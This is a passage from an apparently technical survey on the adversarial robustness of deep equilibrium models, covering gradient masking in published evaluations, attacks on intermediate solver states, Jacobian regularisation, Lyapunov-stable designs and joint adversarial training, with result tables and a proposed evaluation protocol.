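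With caps of 8 forward and 7 backward iterations, the DEQ-Large trained with exact gradients never came near an equilibrium. Its relative residual stayed above 0.75 at every state, and an appendix reports values above 1.0. Returning the all-zero starting state would give a relative residual of exactly 1. The table shows how this one model performed under different attacks.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
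| None | 78.24% |
| PGD, 10 steps, exact gradient | 79.97% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, exact gradient | 80.10% |
| PGD, 10 steps, unrolled gradient | 37.07% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, unrolled gradient | 36.39% |
| Square Attack | 5.95% |

Accuracy is higher under PGD with the exact gradient than with no attack. A working attack can't raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. Here the perturbations corrected more predictions than they spoiled, so the gradient often pointed the wrong way.

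A hundred times as many steps made no difference either. If ten steps had been too few, a thousand should have lowered the accuracy.

Replacing the exact gradient with the unrolled one more than halved the accuracy, although the model and the permitted perturbations were the same. At least 43 of the 80 points of accuracy were therefore due to the attacker's choice of gradient formula.

Square Attack, which needs no gradients, lowered accuracy 30 points further than the unrolled attack did, which is strong evidence that the unrolled gradient was poor too. The model's true robust accuracy is at most 5.95%. On its own, the unrolled attack would have looked trustworthy, because it lowered accuracy a great deal and further steps changed little, as if it had converged.

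Adversarial training probably contributed to the masking. It favours weights that keep the loss low on attacked images, and the loss can be low either because the model is robust or because the attack fails to find the images that would fool it. Yang and colleagues also kept the checkpoint (saved weights) with the highest accuracy under the same PGD attack on a development set. If masking grew during training, this rule would favour the checkpoints with the most masking. An earlier checkpoint may have been more robust despite scoring worse.

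### What restored convergence

Raising the iteration caps during training removed the most obvious signs of masking. The last row shows a model trained with unrolled gradients.

| Forward/backward caps | Clean accuracy | PGD-10, exact | PGD-10, unrolled | Training speed (images per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/7 | 78.24% | 79.97% | 37.07% | 28.3 |
| 18/20 | 73.16% | 39.92% | 40.00% | 22.3 |
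| 30/30 | 81.17% | 41.51% | 37.12% | 7.6 |
| 50/50 | 73.51% | 37.29% | 36.70% | 5.3 |
| 8/7, unrolled training | 78.03% | 48.03% | 42.67% | 35.4 |

With caps of 18 and 20, the two gradients give almost the same result, and PGD is again stronger than Square Attack, which leaves 47.20% accuracy. The model trained with unrolled gradients reached a relative residual of 0.04 within eight forward iterations. Its accuracy was 45.34% under Square Attack and lower under PGD.

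On that last model, the unrolled gradient produces the stronger attack, even though it is supposed to be the approximation. Increasing the number of backward iterations to 20 lowered accuracy under the exact gradient by only about one point, so an unfinished backward solve explains little of the gap. A more likely reason is that the unrolling steps produce this model's final state, so the unrolled gradient differentiates part of the computation behind the prediction.

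A heavier penalty on the size of the state Jacobian did not stabilize the exact-gradient model at caps of 8 and 7. Yang and colleagues raised the penalty's weight in stages to eight times its usual value, but the relative residuals stayed above 0.6. Accuracy under Square Attack peaked at 32.54% with three times the usual weight and fell to 2.72% with eight times. In the run with the heaviest penalty, the spectral radius of J rose far above 1 from the 65th checkpoint on, while accuracy under PGD still looked high, at over 60%.

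### Robustness that appears partway through the solve

Because every state of a DEQ has the same shape, the readout can turn any of them into a prediction. Yang and colleagues fed each intermediate state to the readout and found that every adversarially trained model that converged had an intermediate state that looked much more robust than its final one. The most extreme case was the exact-gradient model with caps of 50 and 50. Under PGD with the unrolled gradient, its accuracy was 36.70% at the final state and 73.93% at the best intermediate state, which was also more accurate on clean images.

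This is only weak evidence that stopping the solver early would work as a simple defence, because PGD had used the gradient at the final state. The attack was therefore aimed at the final output but scored on an earlier one, as in the example with a and b.

### Two attacks on intermediate states

A fair test has to attack the state from which the model computes its prediction. Yang and colleagues developed two estimates of the gradient at an intermediate state and used each in PGD and AutoAttack.

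Their *simultaneous adjoint* runs the backward solve, which produces the adjoint vector u, alongside the forward one. At each step, Broyden's method has a current state zₙ and estimate Cₙ of K⁻¹. The attack keeps a matching vector uₙ, starting from zero, and proceeds as follows.

1. Evaluate J and the loss gradient at zₙ instead of waiting for the equilibrium.
2. Compute how far uₙ is from solving the backward equation there: vₙ = Jᵀuₙ + (∂ℓ/∂z)ᵀ − uₙ.
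3. Correct it with the estimate that the forward solver already holds: uₙ₊₁ = uₙ + β Cₙᵀvₙ, where β is a step size. (The published formula leaves out the transpose, which the backward equation requires.)
4. Use uₙᵀ ∂f/∂x, with the derivative taken at zₙ, as the gradient for the input.

Reusing Cₙ saves the attacker from building a second estimate of the inverse. Yang and colleagues argue that uₙ converges to the usual backward solution if K is invertible everywhere and Cₙ is accurate enough, but the attack doesn't depend on convergence. They set β to the value that made the attack strongest, which was 0.5 for the models trained with unrolled gradients and 0.05 for the 50/50 model.

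The estimates follow the forward solve. In the DEQ-Large trained with unrolled gradients, the vector uₙ₊₁, which the method computes from the state zₙ, always gave the strongest attack on that state.

The other attack, *unrolled intermediates*, computes the unrolled gradient from k damped steps that start at zₙ instead of the final state. The attacker can vary n, k and the damping. Against the third state, the attack worked best when it started from the first state and took a single undamped step. Starting from the third state gave a weak attack. Yang and colleagues suggest that a perturbation needs further iterations to build up its effect, so the gradient has to come from a state earlier than the one under attack.

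Both methods also have a version that averages the gradients from all the intermediate states. The attacker then uses this average to choose a perturbation that affects the whole solve.

### Early and averaged outputs

The same paper builds two defences from the solver's intermediate states. The early-state defence stops the solver at the fixed step that gives the highest accuracy under ordinary PGD on the development set. The averaged-state defence passes the mean of the solver's states to the readout. Neither needs extra memory, because the mean can be computed from a running sum.

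Yang and colleagues score a defence by its lowest accuracy under six attacks, which pair each of the two gradient estimates with one of three targets: the final state, an intermediate state or the average. They define the model's robustness as the score of its best defence. The table applies this rule to DEQ-Large under PGD-10. "Usual attack" means the unrolled gradient at the final state.

| Training | Output used | Clean accuracy | Usual attack | Worst of six attacks |
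|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolled, 8/7 | Final state | 78.03% | 42.67% | 42.67% |
| Unrolled, 8/7 | Early state | 79.57% | 51.90% | 29.38% |
| Unrolled, 8/7 | Averaged state | 79.67% | 49.02% | 47.12% |
| Exact, 50/50 | Final state | 73.51% | 36.70% | 36.70% |
| Exact, 50/50 | Early state | 86.98% | 73.93% | 12.44% |
| Exact, 50/50 | Averaged state | 75.12% | 39.18% | 39.18% |

Early stopping is the worst defence in both models once the attacker targets the state used for the prediction. The 50/50 model loses more than 60 points of accuracy. We should expect such a drop, because the stopping step was chosen for its accuracy under an attack that couldn't target it.

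The averaged state scores higher under attack, but that score may overstate its robustness because none of the six attacks differentiates the averaged output. The closest one averages gradients computed separately at each state, which ignores how early states influence later ones. With only eight forward iterations, an attacker could store every solver step and backpropagate from the average through all of them. Yang and colleagues point out that memory limits don't bind an attacker with full access, yet they report no attack of this kind. The gain from averaging, 4.5 points in the first model and 2.5 in the second, could therefore reflect real robustness or the missing attack.

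The scoring rule can also overstate robustness because it takes the lowest overall accuracy under any single attack, while a real attacker can choose the best attack for each image. Another attack will fool some of the images that survive the strongest one, so the share that survives all six is probably below 47.12%.

### Are DEQs competitive with ordinary networks?

Yang and colleagues call the robustness of their DEQs "competitive with or even slightly higher than" that of ordinary networks of similar size. The comparison uses DEQs trained with unrolled gradients and the averaged-state defence.

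| Model | Parameters | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10M | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% | 48.51% |
| DEQ-Large | 10M | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% | 47.12% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 48M | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% | 52.19% |
| DEQ-XL | 48M | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% | 51.70% |

The description "slightly higher" is true of only one result, DEQ-XL under AutoAttack. If we judge each model by its worst result, as Yang and colleagues do for their defences, both DEQs are behind, by 1.4 and 0.5 points. They also lose 2.9 and 4.9 points on clean images.

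These gaps are too small to support much of a conclusion. Sampling error alone is about half a point on 10,000 test images, and the paper doesn't report variation between training runs. The figures for the ordinary networks come from a different paper. When the same lead author reimplemented DEQ-Large a year later, accuracy was 49.45% under PGD and 47.58% under AutoAttack. The new PGD figure differed from the earlier one by more than two points, more than either gap.

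The comparison depends heavily on averaging, the one defence that nobody attacked directly. Without averaging, the final states of the two DEQs have only 37.27% and 43.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11 and 8 points below the ordinary networks.

The AutoAttack results are another reason for doubt. AutoAttack should be the stronger test, and it lowered the accuracy of the two ordinary networks by 4 to 5 points more than PGD-10 did. For the DEQs, however, it was weaker than PGD-10 in 30 of the 36 combinations of model, defence and attack target. Yang and colleagues suggest that AutoAttack overfits to the gradient it receives, so it finds images that fool one state but not an output built from others. They add that the intermediate gradients are only approximations. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that the standard test was not working properly on these models.

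It also leaves one result unexplained. AutoAttack includes Square Attack and counts an image as robust only if every component fails. On the final state of DEQ-Large, robust accuracy under Square Attack alone was 45.34%, so AutoAttack should give about the same figure or lower. With simultaneous-adjoint gradients at the final state, it gave 51.48%. Bad gradients can't explain the gap, since Square Attack uses none, but a smaller query budget for Square Attack in the AutoAttack run could.

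Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) were more cautious in the later *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, where they wrote that the robustness of the 2022 models "still falls behind" that of comparable deep networks. That is the better reading, because the published numbers are upper bounds on robust accuracy for every model in the table, and the bounds for the DEQs are probably looser.

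### The same problem in neural ODEs

Neural ODEs, which compute their state by solving a differential equation, had shown gradient masking two years earlier. In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) designed an ODE layer whose weights keep the state from growing, and they put this layer at the front of an ordinary network. Without adversarial training, the network kept 62.35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 45.24% for a network of the same basic design trained with the adversarial method TRADES.

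Huang and colleagues then trained larger versions with different solvers. Accuracy under PGD was zero with two solvers that take fixed-size steps, and between 58% and 71% with three that adapt the step size to the input. An ODE network without the stabilising design showed the same split, so the apparent robustness came with the adaptive solvers and not with the stability theorem. Loosening the error tolerance of Dopri5, the best-known adaptive solver of the three, from 0.001 to 0.1 made the solver less accurate but made the model appear more robust, raising its accuracy under PGD from 63.87% to 71.20%.

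Two other attacks exposed the masking. CW uses gradients of the margin between class scores, and SPSA estimates a direction from the scores alone. The network that had kept 62.35% accuracy fell to 0% under CW and 11.68% under SPSA. The TRADES network kept 39.77% and 65.97%, respectively.

According to Huang and colleagues, small changes in the input alter the step sizes, which disturbs the gradient. CW's success complicates this explanation, because CW also needs gradients through the adaptive solver and evidently got usable ones. The loss function may have contributed, since the gradient of the cross-entropy loss in their PGD attack can vanish when class scores are large. Whatever the cause, PGD alone gave a badly wrong measure of robustness. *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) argued that neural ODEs are naturally more robust than ordinary residual networks,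 partly because adaptive solvers limit the error that adversarial noise can cause. Huang's results mean that gradient attacks alone can't establish such a claim.

The parallel with DEQs is close but not exact. Yang and colleagues describe the neural ODEs as adversarially trained, but Huang and colleagues trained theirs in the ordinary way, so masking doesn't require adversarial training. Among DEQs, however, PGD immediately succeeded against the ordinarily trained models, and masking appeared only in the adversarially trained ones.

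### Work since 2022

No independent re-evaluation of these DEQs seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) still cites the 2022 paper as the work on how to attack DEQs correctly.

One recent design could remove part of the difficulty. McCallum, Arora and Foster (2025), in *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models*, treat the finite sequence of solver steps as the model and compute the gradient of that. Their solver keeps two copies of the state, y and z, and updates them in turn:

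yₙ₊₁ = (1 − β)yₙ + β f(zₙ, x)

zₙ₊₁ = (1 − β)zₙ + β f(yₙ₊₁, x)

Given the later pair, one can solve the second equation for zₙ and then the first for yₙ. The backward pass can therefore reconstruct every earlier state, so the forward pass need not store them. The resulting gradient is exact up to rounding, even if the solver has not converged. McCallum and colleagues developed the method for training and tested it on language modelling and image classification. It would give an adversary a gradient that matches the prediction the solver produced.

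Even a correct gradient describes only the model's local behavior. In the cycling example above, the derivative through all 20 evaluations is 0.007, which is the true slope of the returned state at x = 0.01 but does not reveal the jump at x = 0. Gradient-free attacks are therefore still necessary even when a model's gradients are exact.

### A protocol for evaluating a DEQ

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a general checklist for testing robustness, published by Carlini and colleagues in 2019. The checklist calls for attacks adapted to the defence, a diverse set of attacks, and checks that the attacks have converged. A credible evaluation of a DEQ would apply that advice as follows.

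1. Specify the program under test: the solver, tolerance, iteration cap, starting state and numerical precision, and whether the prediction uses the final, an early or the averaged state. Changing any of these creates a different model that needs its own test.

2. Report the residual for each input, both clean and attacked. A small residual says nothing about robustness: in their 2023 paper, Yang and colleagues found similar residuals on clean and attacked images.

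3. Check the gradient against the program. Move the input slightly back and forth along random directions, run the full solver each time, and compare the change in the loss with the change that the gradient predicts. This needs only forward solves and would catch many errors before any attack begins.

4. Run PGD with several gradients: the exact one with a tight backward tolerance, the unrolled one with different numbers of steps, both kinds of intermediate gradient, and full backpropagation through the solver to the output that makes the prediction. Use a margin loss as well as cross-entropy, and repeat from random starting points.

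5. Run Square Attack on the same output with a large query budget. If it beats the gradient attacks, go back to step 4, because they are not yet good enough.

6. Vary the perturbation size. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) warns that a test at a single size can mistake a failed attack for robustness. Accuracy should fall as the limit grows. At half the brightness range, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so a working attack must leave at most 10% on ten equally common classes.

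7. Score each image by the worst attack on it, and try every successful adversarial image on the other output states and solver settings. An image found with 50 iterations may also fool the model at 8, where the gradient is worse.

8. Choose the checkpoint, the stopping step and the defence on separate data with the strongest attacks from the steps above. Train several DEQs from different random starts, and train the ordinary networks with the same data, training attack and tuning effort. Without that last step, a gap of one or two points can't be put down to the architecture.

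## Training for stability and training against attacks

Training a DEQ so that its solver converges makes solves faster and more reliable, which matters because a failed solve can spoil a prediction or hide a weakness. This training does not by itself protect the model against changed inputs, because a model can recover from any disturbance of its state and still respond strongly to a small disturbance of its input.

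### Two kinds of disturbance

If the input x is fixed and the state is pushed slightly away from its equilibrium, plain iteration brings it back when every eigenvalue of J has magnitude below 1. If x changes by δ, the equilibrium itself moves by about K⁻¹Bδ, where B is the derivative of the layer with respect to the input, and a solver that works perfectly takes the state to the new equilibrium. This shift depends on both J and B, whereas stability under the first disturbance depends only on J.

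Solver stability and adversarial robustness are completely separate in a linear layer with a single state variable, z = wz + bx. The equilibrium is bx/(1 − w), so different pairs of w and b can give the same result.

| w | b | Equilibrium | Evaluations for a thousandfold error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 10x | 66 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10x | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 10x | 1 |

All three models compute the same function of x, although the number of solver evaluations falls from 66 to one across them. Once the solver has converged, an attack on x therefore has exactly the same effect on each model.

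The contraction bound L_x/(1 − κ) allows for this, because reducing the contraction factor κ improves the bound only if the layer's Lipschitz constant in x, L_x, doesn't rise to compensate. In the table, L_x rises from 1 to 10. Training will tend to produce the same trade-off whenever the task requires a steep function, because the loss depends on the equilibrium and not on how much each of the two weights contributes to it.

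### Penalising the state Jacobian

The best-known method for stabilising a DEQ is Jacobian regularisation, which adds a penalty on the size of J to the training loss. Bai and colleagues wanted to control the spectral radius ρ(J), since it determines whether plain iteration converges near the equilibrium in both the forward and the backward solve. Computing it exactly is out of the question for a large model, and even estimating the largest singular value by repeated multiplication takes too many products with J. They therefore penalised an upper bound:

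ρ(J) ≤ ‖J‖₂ ≤ ‖J‖_F

The last quantity is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The three values are 0.9, 1.53 and 1.62 for the earlier non-normal 2 × 2 example, which has 0.9 on the diagonal and a coupling of 1.

The Frobenius norm has a cheap random estimate, due to Hutchinson. Draw a vector ε whose entries are independent standard normal numbers. The average of εεᵀ is the identity, so

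E‖εᵀJ‖² = E[εᵀJJᵀε] = tr(JJᵀ) = ‖J‖_F²

Automatic differentiation supplies εᵀJ without forming J, at about the cost of one iteration of the backward solver. The training loss becomes

ℓ + γ‖εᵀJ‖²/d

where d is the number of state variables and γ sets the strength of the penalty. A single random vector per input is noisy, but the noise averages out over a batch, and Bai and colleagues found that one was enough. They also applied the penalty only to a random share of training steps, from 5% on CIFAR-10 to 35% on WikiText-103, because penalties on Jacobians usually cost some accuracy.

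Penalties that take less computation can fail badly. An earlier method for recurrent vision models penalised the column sums of the Jacobian J, but Bai and colleagues point out that these sums can be zero even when J has a large eigenvalue. For example, the matrix [[2, −2], [−2, 2]] has column sums of zero and an eigenvalue of 4.

The penalty cut the number of evaluations by about half or more in every large experiment. The table gives perplexity for WikiText-103 and accuracy for the image tasks.

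| Task | Evaluations without penalty | Evaluations with penalty | Result without penalty | Result with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | 30 | 12 | 24.0 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17 | 6 | 93.6% | 93.1% |
| ImageNet, small model | 27 | 14 | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet, large model | 30 | 15 | 77.5% | 76.8% |

The small losses in quality are consistent across the four rows, but they are much smaller than the loss from stopping an unregularised language model after 12 evaluations, which gave a perplexity of 29.2. Regularisation cut the language model's training time from 3.1 to 1.5 times that of a comparable 18-layer transformer. It raised memory use in training from 3.9 to 4.8 GB, about half of what the transformer needed.

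The penalty also made it possible to train designs that had failed without it. The transformer-based DEQ without normalisation at the end of its layer had diverged during training, but with the penalty it reached a perplexity of 24.5 with 14 evaluations. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks the weights themselves, did not have the same effect. With a very small amount of it, the language model began to diverge after about 50,000 steps. Bai and colleagues suggest that J depends as much on the layer's nonlinear parts, such as attention, as on the size of its weights.

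Choosing γ is a compromise. On CIFAR-10, with the solver capped at six evaluations, accuracy was 92.9% at γ = 0.1, 93.1% at 0.6 and 92.7% at 1.2. When the solver stopped after one evaluation, the weakest penalty (γ = 0.1) gave the lowest accuracy, 82.4%, compared with 85.8% at 0.6.

Bai and colleagues report that the penalty only alleviates the growing instability. With γ fixed, the norm of J still rose throughout training, though more slowly than without the penalty, and they had to increase γ over time on the larger tasks. Some slow convergence is also unrelated to conditioning. A convolutional layer that sees a 5 × 5 patch needs many iterations to carry information across a 1024 × 1024 image, and forcing it to converge in six iterations would leave most of the image out of the prediction.

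The penalty has another weakness, which matters more for robustness than for speed. Because of the division by d, it measures the average squared singular value of J, not the largest. The language model has about 110,000 state variables per text sequence. If one singular value rises from 0.5 to 10 while the rest stay at 0.5, the penalty rises only from 0.2500 to 0.2509. J can therefore have an eigenvalue of 1, which makes K singular, with almost no effect on the penalty. The penalty works well in practice because training evidently changes many directions together, but a low value doesn't rule out a single very sensitive direction, which is enough for an attacker to exploit.

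### A stabilised DEQ under attack

A small experiment by Bai and colleagues suggests that solver stability and input sensitivity can vary separately in trained models, as they do in the linear example. They fitted a curve using a DEQ with about 200 parameters and a single state variable, with penalty strengths of 0, 2 and 4. All three models learned almost the same equilibrium function. The penalty flattened the layer in the z direction and made the solver much faster, but the output still moved by nearly the same amount when the input changed.

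The most direct test on images of whether training for stability protects against attacks is a CIFAR-10 model that Yang and colleagues trained without adversarial examples. They used the recipe of Bai and colleagues, including the Jacobian penalty with a weight of 0.4. The model's accuracy fell from 92.53% to zero under ten steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

Stopping the solver at a different state didn't help. The first intermediate state kept 2.00% accuracy under this attack, but it classified only 38.81% of clean images correctly. Accuracy under attack was zero from the second state on, although the second state classified 82.62% of clean images correctly. Averaging the states gave 87.31% accuracy on clean images and zero under attack. The attacks designed for intermediate states reduced the first state's accuracy to 1.31%.

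The result shows that Jacobian regularisation is not sufficient for robustness at this perturbation size. It doesn't show how much the penalty contributes, since Yang and colleagues report no matching model trained without it. Models trained with and without the penalty might both score zero at 8/255 and still differ at 1/255. Comparing models that differ only in γ at several perturbation limits would measure the penalty's contribution with little effort.

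Their adversarially trained models, which had the same architecture and default penalty weight, are a more informative comparison. The versions whose solvers converged kept between 36.7% and 42.7% accuracy under PGD with the unrolled gradient. In the best of them, the average spectral radius stayed at or below about 1 throughout training. A model with a stable solver could therefore be robust or not, depending on whether its training had included attacked images.

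Ordinary training does not penalize sensitivity to adversarial changes, even when K is well conditioned. The loss on clean images depends on where the equilibrium lies for those images, so it does not increase if a tiny, unnatural change to the pixels would move the equilibrium across a class boundary.

### Why training may keep K invertible

Nothing in an ordinary DEQ prevents K from becoming singular during training, yet many DEQs train successfully. The 2025 paper *Gradient descent dynamics for deep equilibrium models* partly explains this by proving a conservation law for linear DEQs. We can derive the law from the linear layer above.

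Write k = 1 − w, so that the equilibrium is sx with slope s = b/k. The loss depends on the weights only through s. Let ℓ′ be its derivative with respect to s. If the weights follow the negative gradient in infinitely small steps, a process known as gradient flow, then

db/dt = −ℓ′/k and dk/dt = ℓ′b/k²

Multiply the first equation by b and the second by k, and add them:

b db/dt + k dk/dt = −ℓ′b/k + ℓ′b/k = 0

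Therefore b² + k² is constant, and the weights move along a circle. There, k can approach zero only if the slope b/k grows without limit. The slope can't do this if the loss falls during training and has its minimum at a finite slope.

Suppose training starts with w = 0 and b = 0.1, and the data require a slope of 10. The conserved quantity is 1.01, and the only point on the circle with k positive and the right slope is k = 0.1, b = 1, so gradient flow ends at w = 0.9. K stays invertible, but it has fallen from 1 to 0.1, and the solver now needs 66 evaluations instead of one to reduce the error a thousandfold. The slowdown that Bai and colleagues observed in large models could have the same simple mechanism, in which part of the extra steepness a task requires comes from feedback through the state.

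The calculation carries over to matrices. In a linear DEQ with input matrix B and freely trained weights, KKᵀ + BBᵀ stays constant. Let c be its smallest eigenvalue and M = K⁻¹B the sensitivity matrix. Substituting B = KM gives

σ_min(K)² ≥ c/(1 + ‖M‖²)

The smallest singular value of K can therefore approach zero only if the sensitivity becomes very large, so in this setting an ill-conditioned K indicates a steep learned function. However, a steep function can also have a well-conditioned K. For example, adding the Jacobian penalty γw² to the loss of the one-variable model would move the solution to w = 0 and b = 10, where K is perfectly conditioned but the slope is still 10.

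This result depends on several assumptions that don't hold in a real model. Training takes steps of finite size, and because the gradient is perpendicular to the vector (b, k), each step increases b² + k². Near k = 0, the gradient can be large enough to carry k past zero. In a nonlinear layer, K also changes with the input, so training could keep K well conditioned at every training image and still leave a fold a short distance away.

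### Raising the small singular values in the backward pass

A different kind of remedy leaves the forward model alone and repairs only the gradient. Silva calls it Response Renormalization in an August 2026 preprint. The problem it addresses is easiest to see in the singular value decomposition K = UΣVᵀ. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the equilibrium, the vector that the backward solve should return is

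K⁻ᵀg = Σᵢ (vᵢᵀg/σᵢ) uᵢ

If σᵢ is very small and the loss changes along vᵢ, the term containing σᵢ dominates the sum. The weight update then becomes large and erratic.

Silva's method replaces each singular value σ below a chosen threshold with a larger floor value and leaves the rest unchanged. If the threshold and floor are both 0.1, the gain 1/σ falls from 100 to 10 for a singular value of 0.01 and stays at 2 for a singular value of 0.5. Tikhonov regularisation, the standard remedy for ill-conditioned equations, replaces 1/σ with σ/(σ² + μ²) in every direction. With μ = 0.1, the two gains become 0.99 and 1.92, so Tikhonov regularisation almost removes the near-singular direction and also changes the well-conditioned one.

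The floor can be fixed, or it can rise as the singular value falls, up to twofold in one version. For a large model, estimates of the smallest singular values and their vectors can replace the full decomposition. Numerical methods can compute these estimates from products with K and Kᵀ.

The price is a bias, which Silva states exactly. For each lifted direction, the error in the backward vector is

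(vᵢᵀg)(1/σᵢ,new − 1/σᵢ) uᵢ

In the example, the lifted component shrinks by 90%, while the other components remain correct. Silva interprets the result in two ways. If the equilibrium equation includes a correction anchored at a fixed reference state, the result is the exact gradient of that altered equation. If the lifted inverse is instead used at the original equilibrium, the result is only a surrogate for the true gradient.

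Silva tested the method on 23 families of physics problems, including partial differential equations and particle systems. The lifted models' test error was at most 5% higher than that of models trained by exact implicit differentiation in more than 98% of comparisons on static problems and 95% on problems that evolve in time. On a group of 13 public datasets, the fixed and adaptive versions both stayed within this 5% margin in all 65 static comparisons. At the seventh predicted time step, the fixed version did so in 59 of 60 comparisons and the adaptive version in 57.

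These figures are good evidence that the bias rarely harms prediction, but weaker evidence that it helps, because a method that did nothing would also be no more than 5% worse. They measure prediction error on physics tasks, so they are not evidence about accuracy under attack.

For fixed weights, the method leaves the equilibrium as sensitive as before but can make the model look less sensitive. It damps the directions in which a small change to the state equation moves the equilibrium furthest, so PGD with the lifted gradient could miss the most effective perturbation. Anyone who trains with this method should evaluate robustness with the unmodified gradient, and adversarial training should probably use it to generate attacks too.

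### Lyapunov stability as a defence

*Lyapunov-Stable Deep Equilibrium Models* (Chu and colleagues, 2024) tries to make a DEQ robust by designing it so that its fixed points are stable. A fixed point is stable in this sense if it has a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a non-negative number that is zero only at the fixed point and falls as the state evolves. A state that starts near such a fixed point stays near it and converges to it.

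They also add orthogonal layers after the stable module to keep different fixed points apart, since stable fixed points can otherwise lie close together, which would make the predicted class easy to change. They report better accuracy under well-known attacks, and a further gain when they combine the design with adversarial training.

The Lyapunov guarantee by itself covers disturbances to the starting state, but not to the input. The running example with w = 0.9 satisfies it for every x, because each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by at most 0.81. Yet changing x from 0.1 to −0.1 still flips the sign of the equilibrium, and since the new equilibrium is also stable, the solver converges to the wrong one.

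Lyapunov stability is a sounder argument for adversarial robustness in neural ODEs where the image only sets the starting state, because disturbing the image then only disturbs the start. A DEQ normally feeds the image x into every evaluation of the layer, so disturbing x also changes the equation being solved. Orthogonal layers don't fix this, since they preserve the distance between two equilibria whether those belong to different classes or to one image before and after an attack. The case for this defence therefore depends on its measured accuracy, and convincing evidence would need both attacks that follow the actual solver and attacks that don't use gradients.

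### Solving for the state and the attack together

Adversarial training addresses changed inputs directly, but it is slow on a DEQ. The joint method of Gurumurthy and colleagues speeds it up by moving the state, the backward vector and the attacked input at every step:

zₖ₊₁ = (1 − α)zₖ + α f(zₖ, xₖ)

uₖ₊₁ = (1 − β)uₖ + β(Jᵀuₖ + (∂ℓ/∂z)ᵀ)

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + ηBᵀuₖ

with J, B and the loss gradient taken at the current state and input, and with the perturbation kept within its limit. Anderson acceleration then speeds up the combined iteration. If everything converges, z is the equilibrium for the attacked input, u is the correct backward vector there, and x is a point where the attack can make no further progress to first order. The same u also supplies the gradient for the weights, so training needs no additional backward solve.

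On a single MNIST image, 80 joint iterations took 1.4 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds for 20 steps of PGD. The convergence guarantee is weak because it requires the combined system of z, u and x to be strongly monotone. A well-behaved layer f doesn't ensure this, since each update depends on the others. The joint system needed 50 to 100 iterations, while an ordinary DEQ often needs 10 to 20.

Gurumurthy and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST for 10 epochs and on CIFAR-10 for 20, with an ℓ2 limit of 1. They applied PGD and the joint attack to each model.

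| Data | Training | Clean | PGD | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.45% | 80.10% | 65.88% |
| MNIST | With PGD | 99.18% | 96.53% | 95.74% |
| MNIST | With joint attack | 99.32% | 95.74% | 96.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 78.47% | 2.38% | 3.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | With PGD | 54.91% | 37.40% | 36.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | With joint attack | 55.54% | 37.31% | 37.77% |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 model is separate evidence for Yang and colleagues' result that, without adversarial training, a DEQ has almost no robustness to ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks. Training with the joint attack raised accuracy under attack to about the same level as training with PGD, in roughly a third of the time. Both methods lowered accuracy on clean images by about 23 points.

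The figures near 37% are best read as upper bounds on robust accuracy, because the evaluation used only these two attacks. Both rely on gradients, and the evaluation included neither a gradient-free attack nor one aimed at intermediate states. On the ordinary MNIST model, the joint attack lowered accuracy 14 points further than PGD did, so PGD alone would have overstated that model's robustness. All four adversarially trained models also scored 0.5 to 1.2 points higher against the attack they had trained on than against the other.

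Gurumurthy and colleagues add that stopping the joint iteration early during adversarial training would reduce robustness significantly. An unfinished iteration produces a weak attack, and a model trained on weak attacks learns to resist only those. The speed advantage therefore depends on the joint iteration converging, which adversarial training tends to make harder.

### Training on intermediate states

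A 2023 follow-up study by Yang and colleagues is the most thoroughly tested attempt to use a DEQ's structure as a defence. It starts from the observation that adversarial training normally computes the loss only from the solver's final state, even though an attacked image can push the solver's path off course from the first step.

The first of its two methods changes training. For each attacked batch, it picks one of the solver's eight states at random, passes it to the readout and computes the loss there. Over time, every stage of the solve is trained directly. Training is also faster, at 39.9 images per second compared with 30.2 for PGD training, because the solver can stop at the chosen state. In the resulting models, the states for clean and attacked versions of an image differed less throughout the solve.

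The second method changes the input during prediction. It builds on an observation about entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes. On average, more than three quarters of clean images had lower prediction entropy than their attacked versions. The defence therefore nudges each incoming image towards a more confident prediction:

1. After every second solver step, compute the entropy of the prediction that one further application of the layer would give.
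2. Take ten gradient steps of size 2/255 on the image to reduce that entropy, never moving a pixel more than 8/255 from the value received.
3. Recompute the current state with the adjusted image and continue the solve.

Yang and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. They combined the methods with PGD training and with TRADES, which adds a penalty for differences between predictions on clean and attacked images. Every model predicted from the second-to-last solver state.

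| Training | Added method | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | None | 77.89% | 49.45% | 47.58% |
| PGD | Input updates | 77.51% | 51.62% | 49.31% |
| PGD | Random states | 78.93% | 48.18% | 48.09% |
| PGD | Both | 80.63% | 49.22% | 43.79% |
| TRADES | None | 74.92% | 50.46% | 50.33% |
| TRADES | Input updates | 73.80% | 51.41% | 50.52% |
| TRADES | Random states | 77.64% | 51.10% | 49.64% |
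| TRADES | Both | 78.89% | 55.18% | 51.50% |

The best DEQ kept 51.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.14% for a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES. Yang and colleagues present this as evidence that a DEQ can outperform a strong conventional network. A DEQ trained with TRADES alone reached 50.33%, so the new methods account for only about half of the lead. The ResNet was 2.6 points more accurate on clean images.

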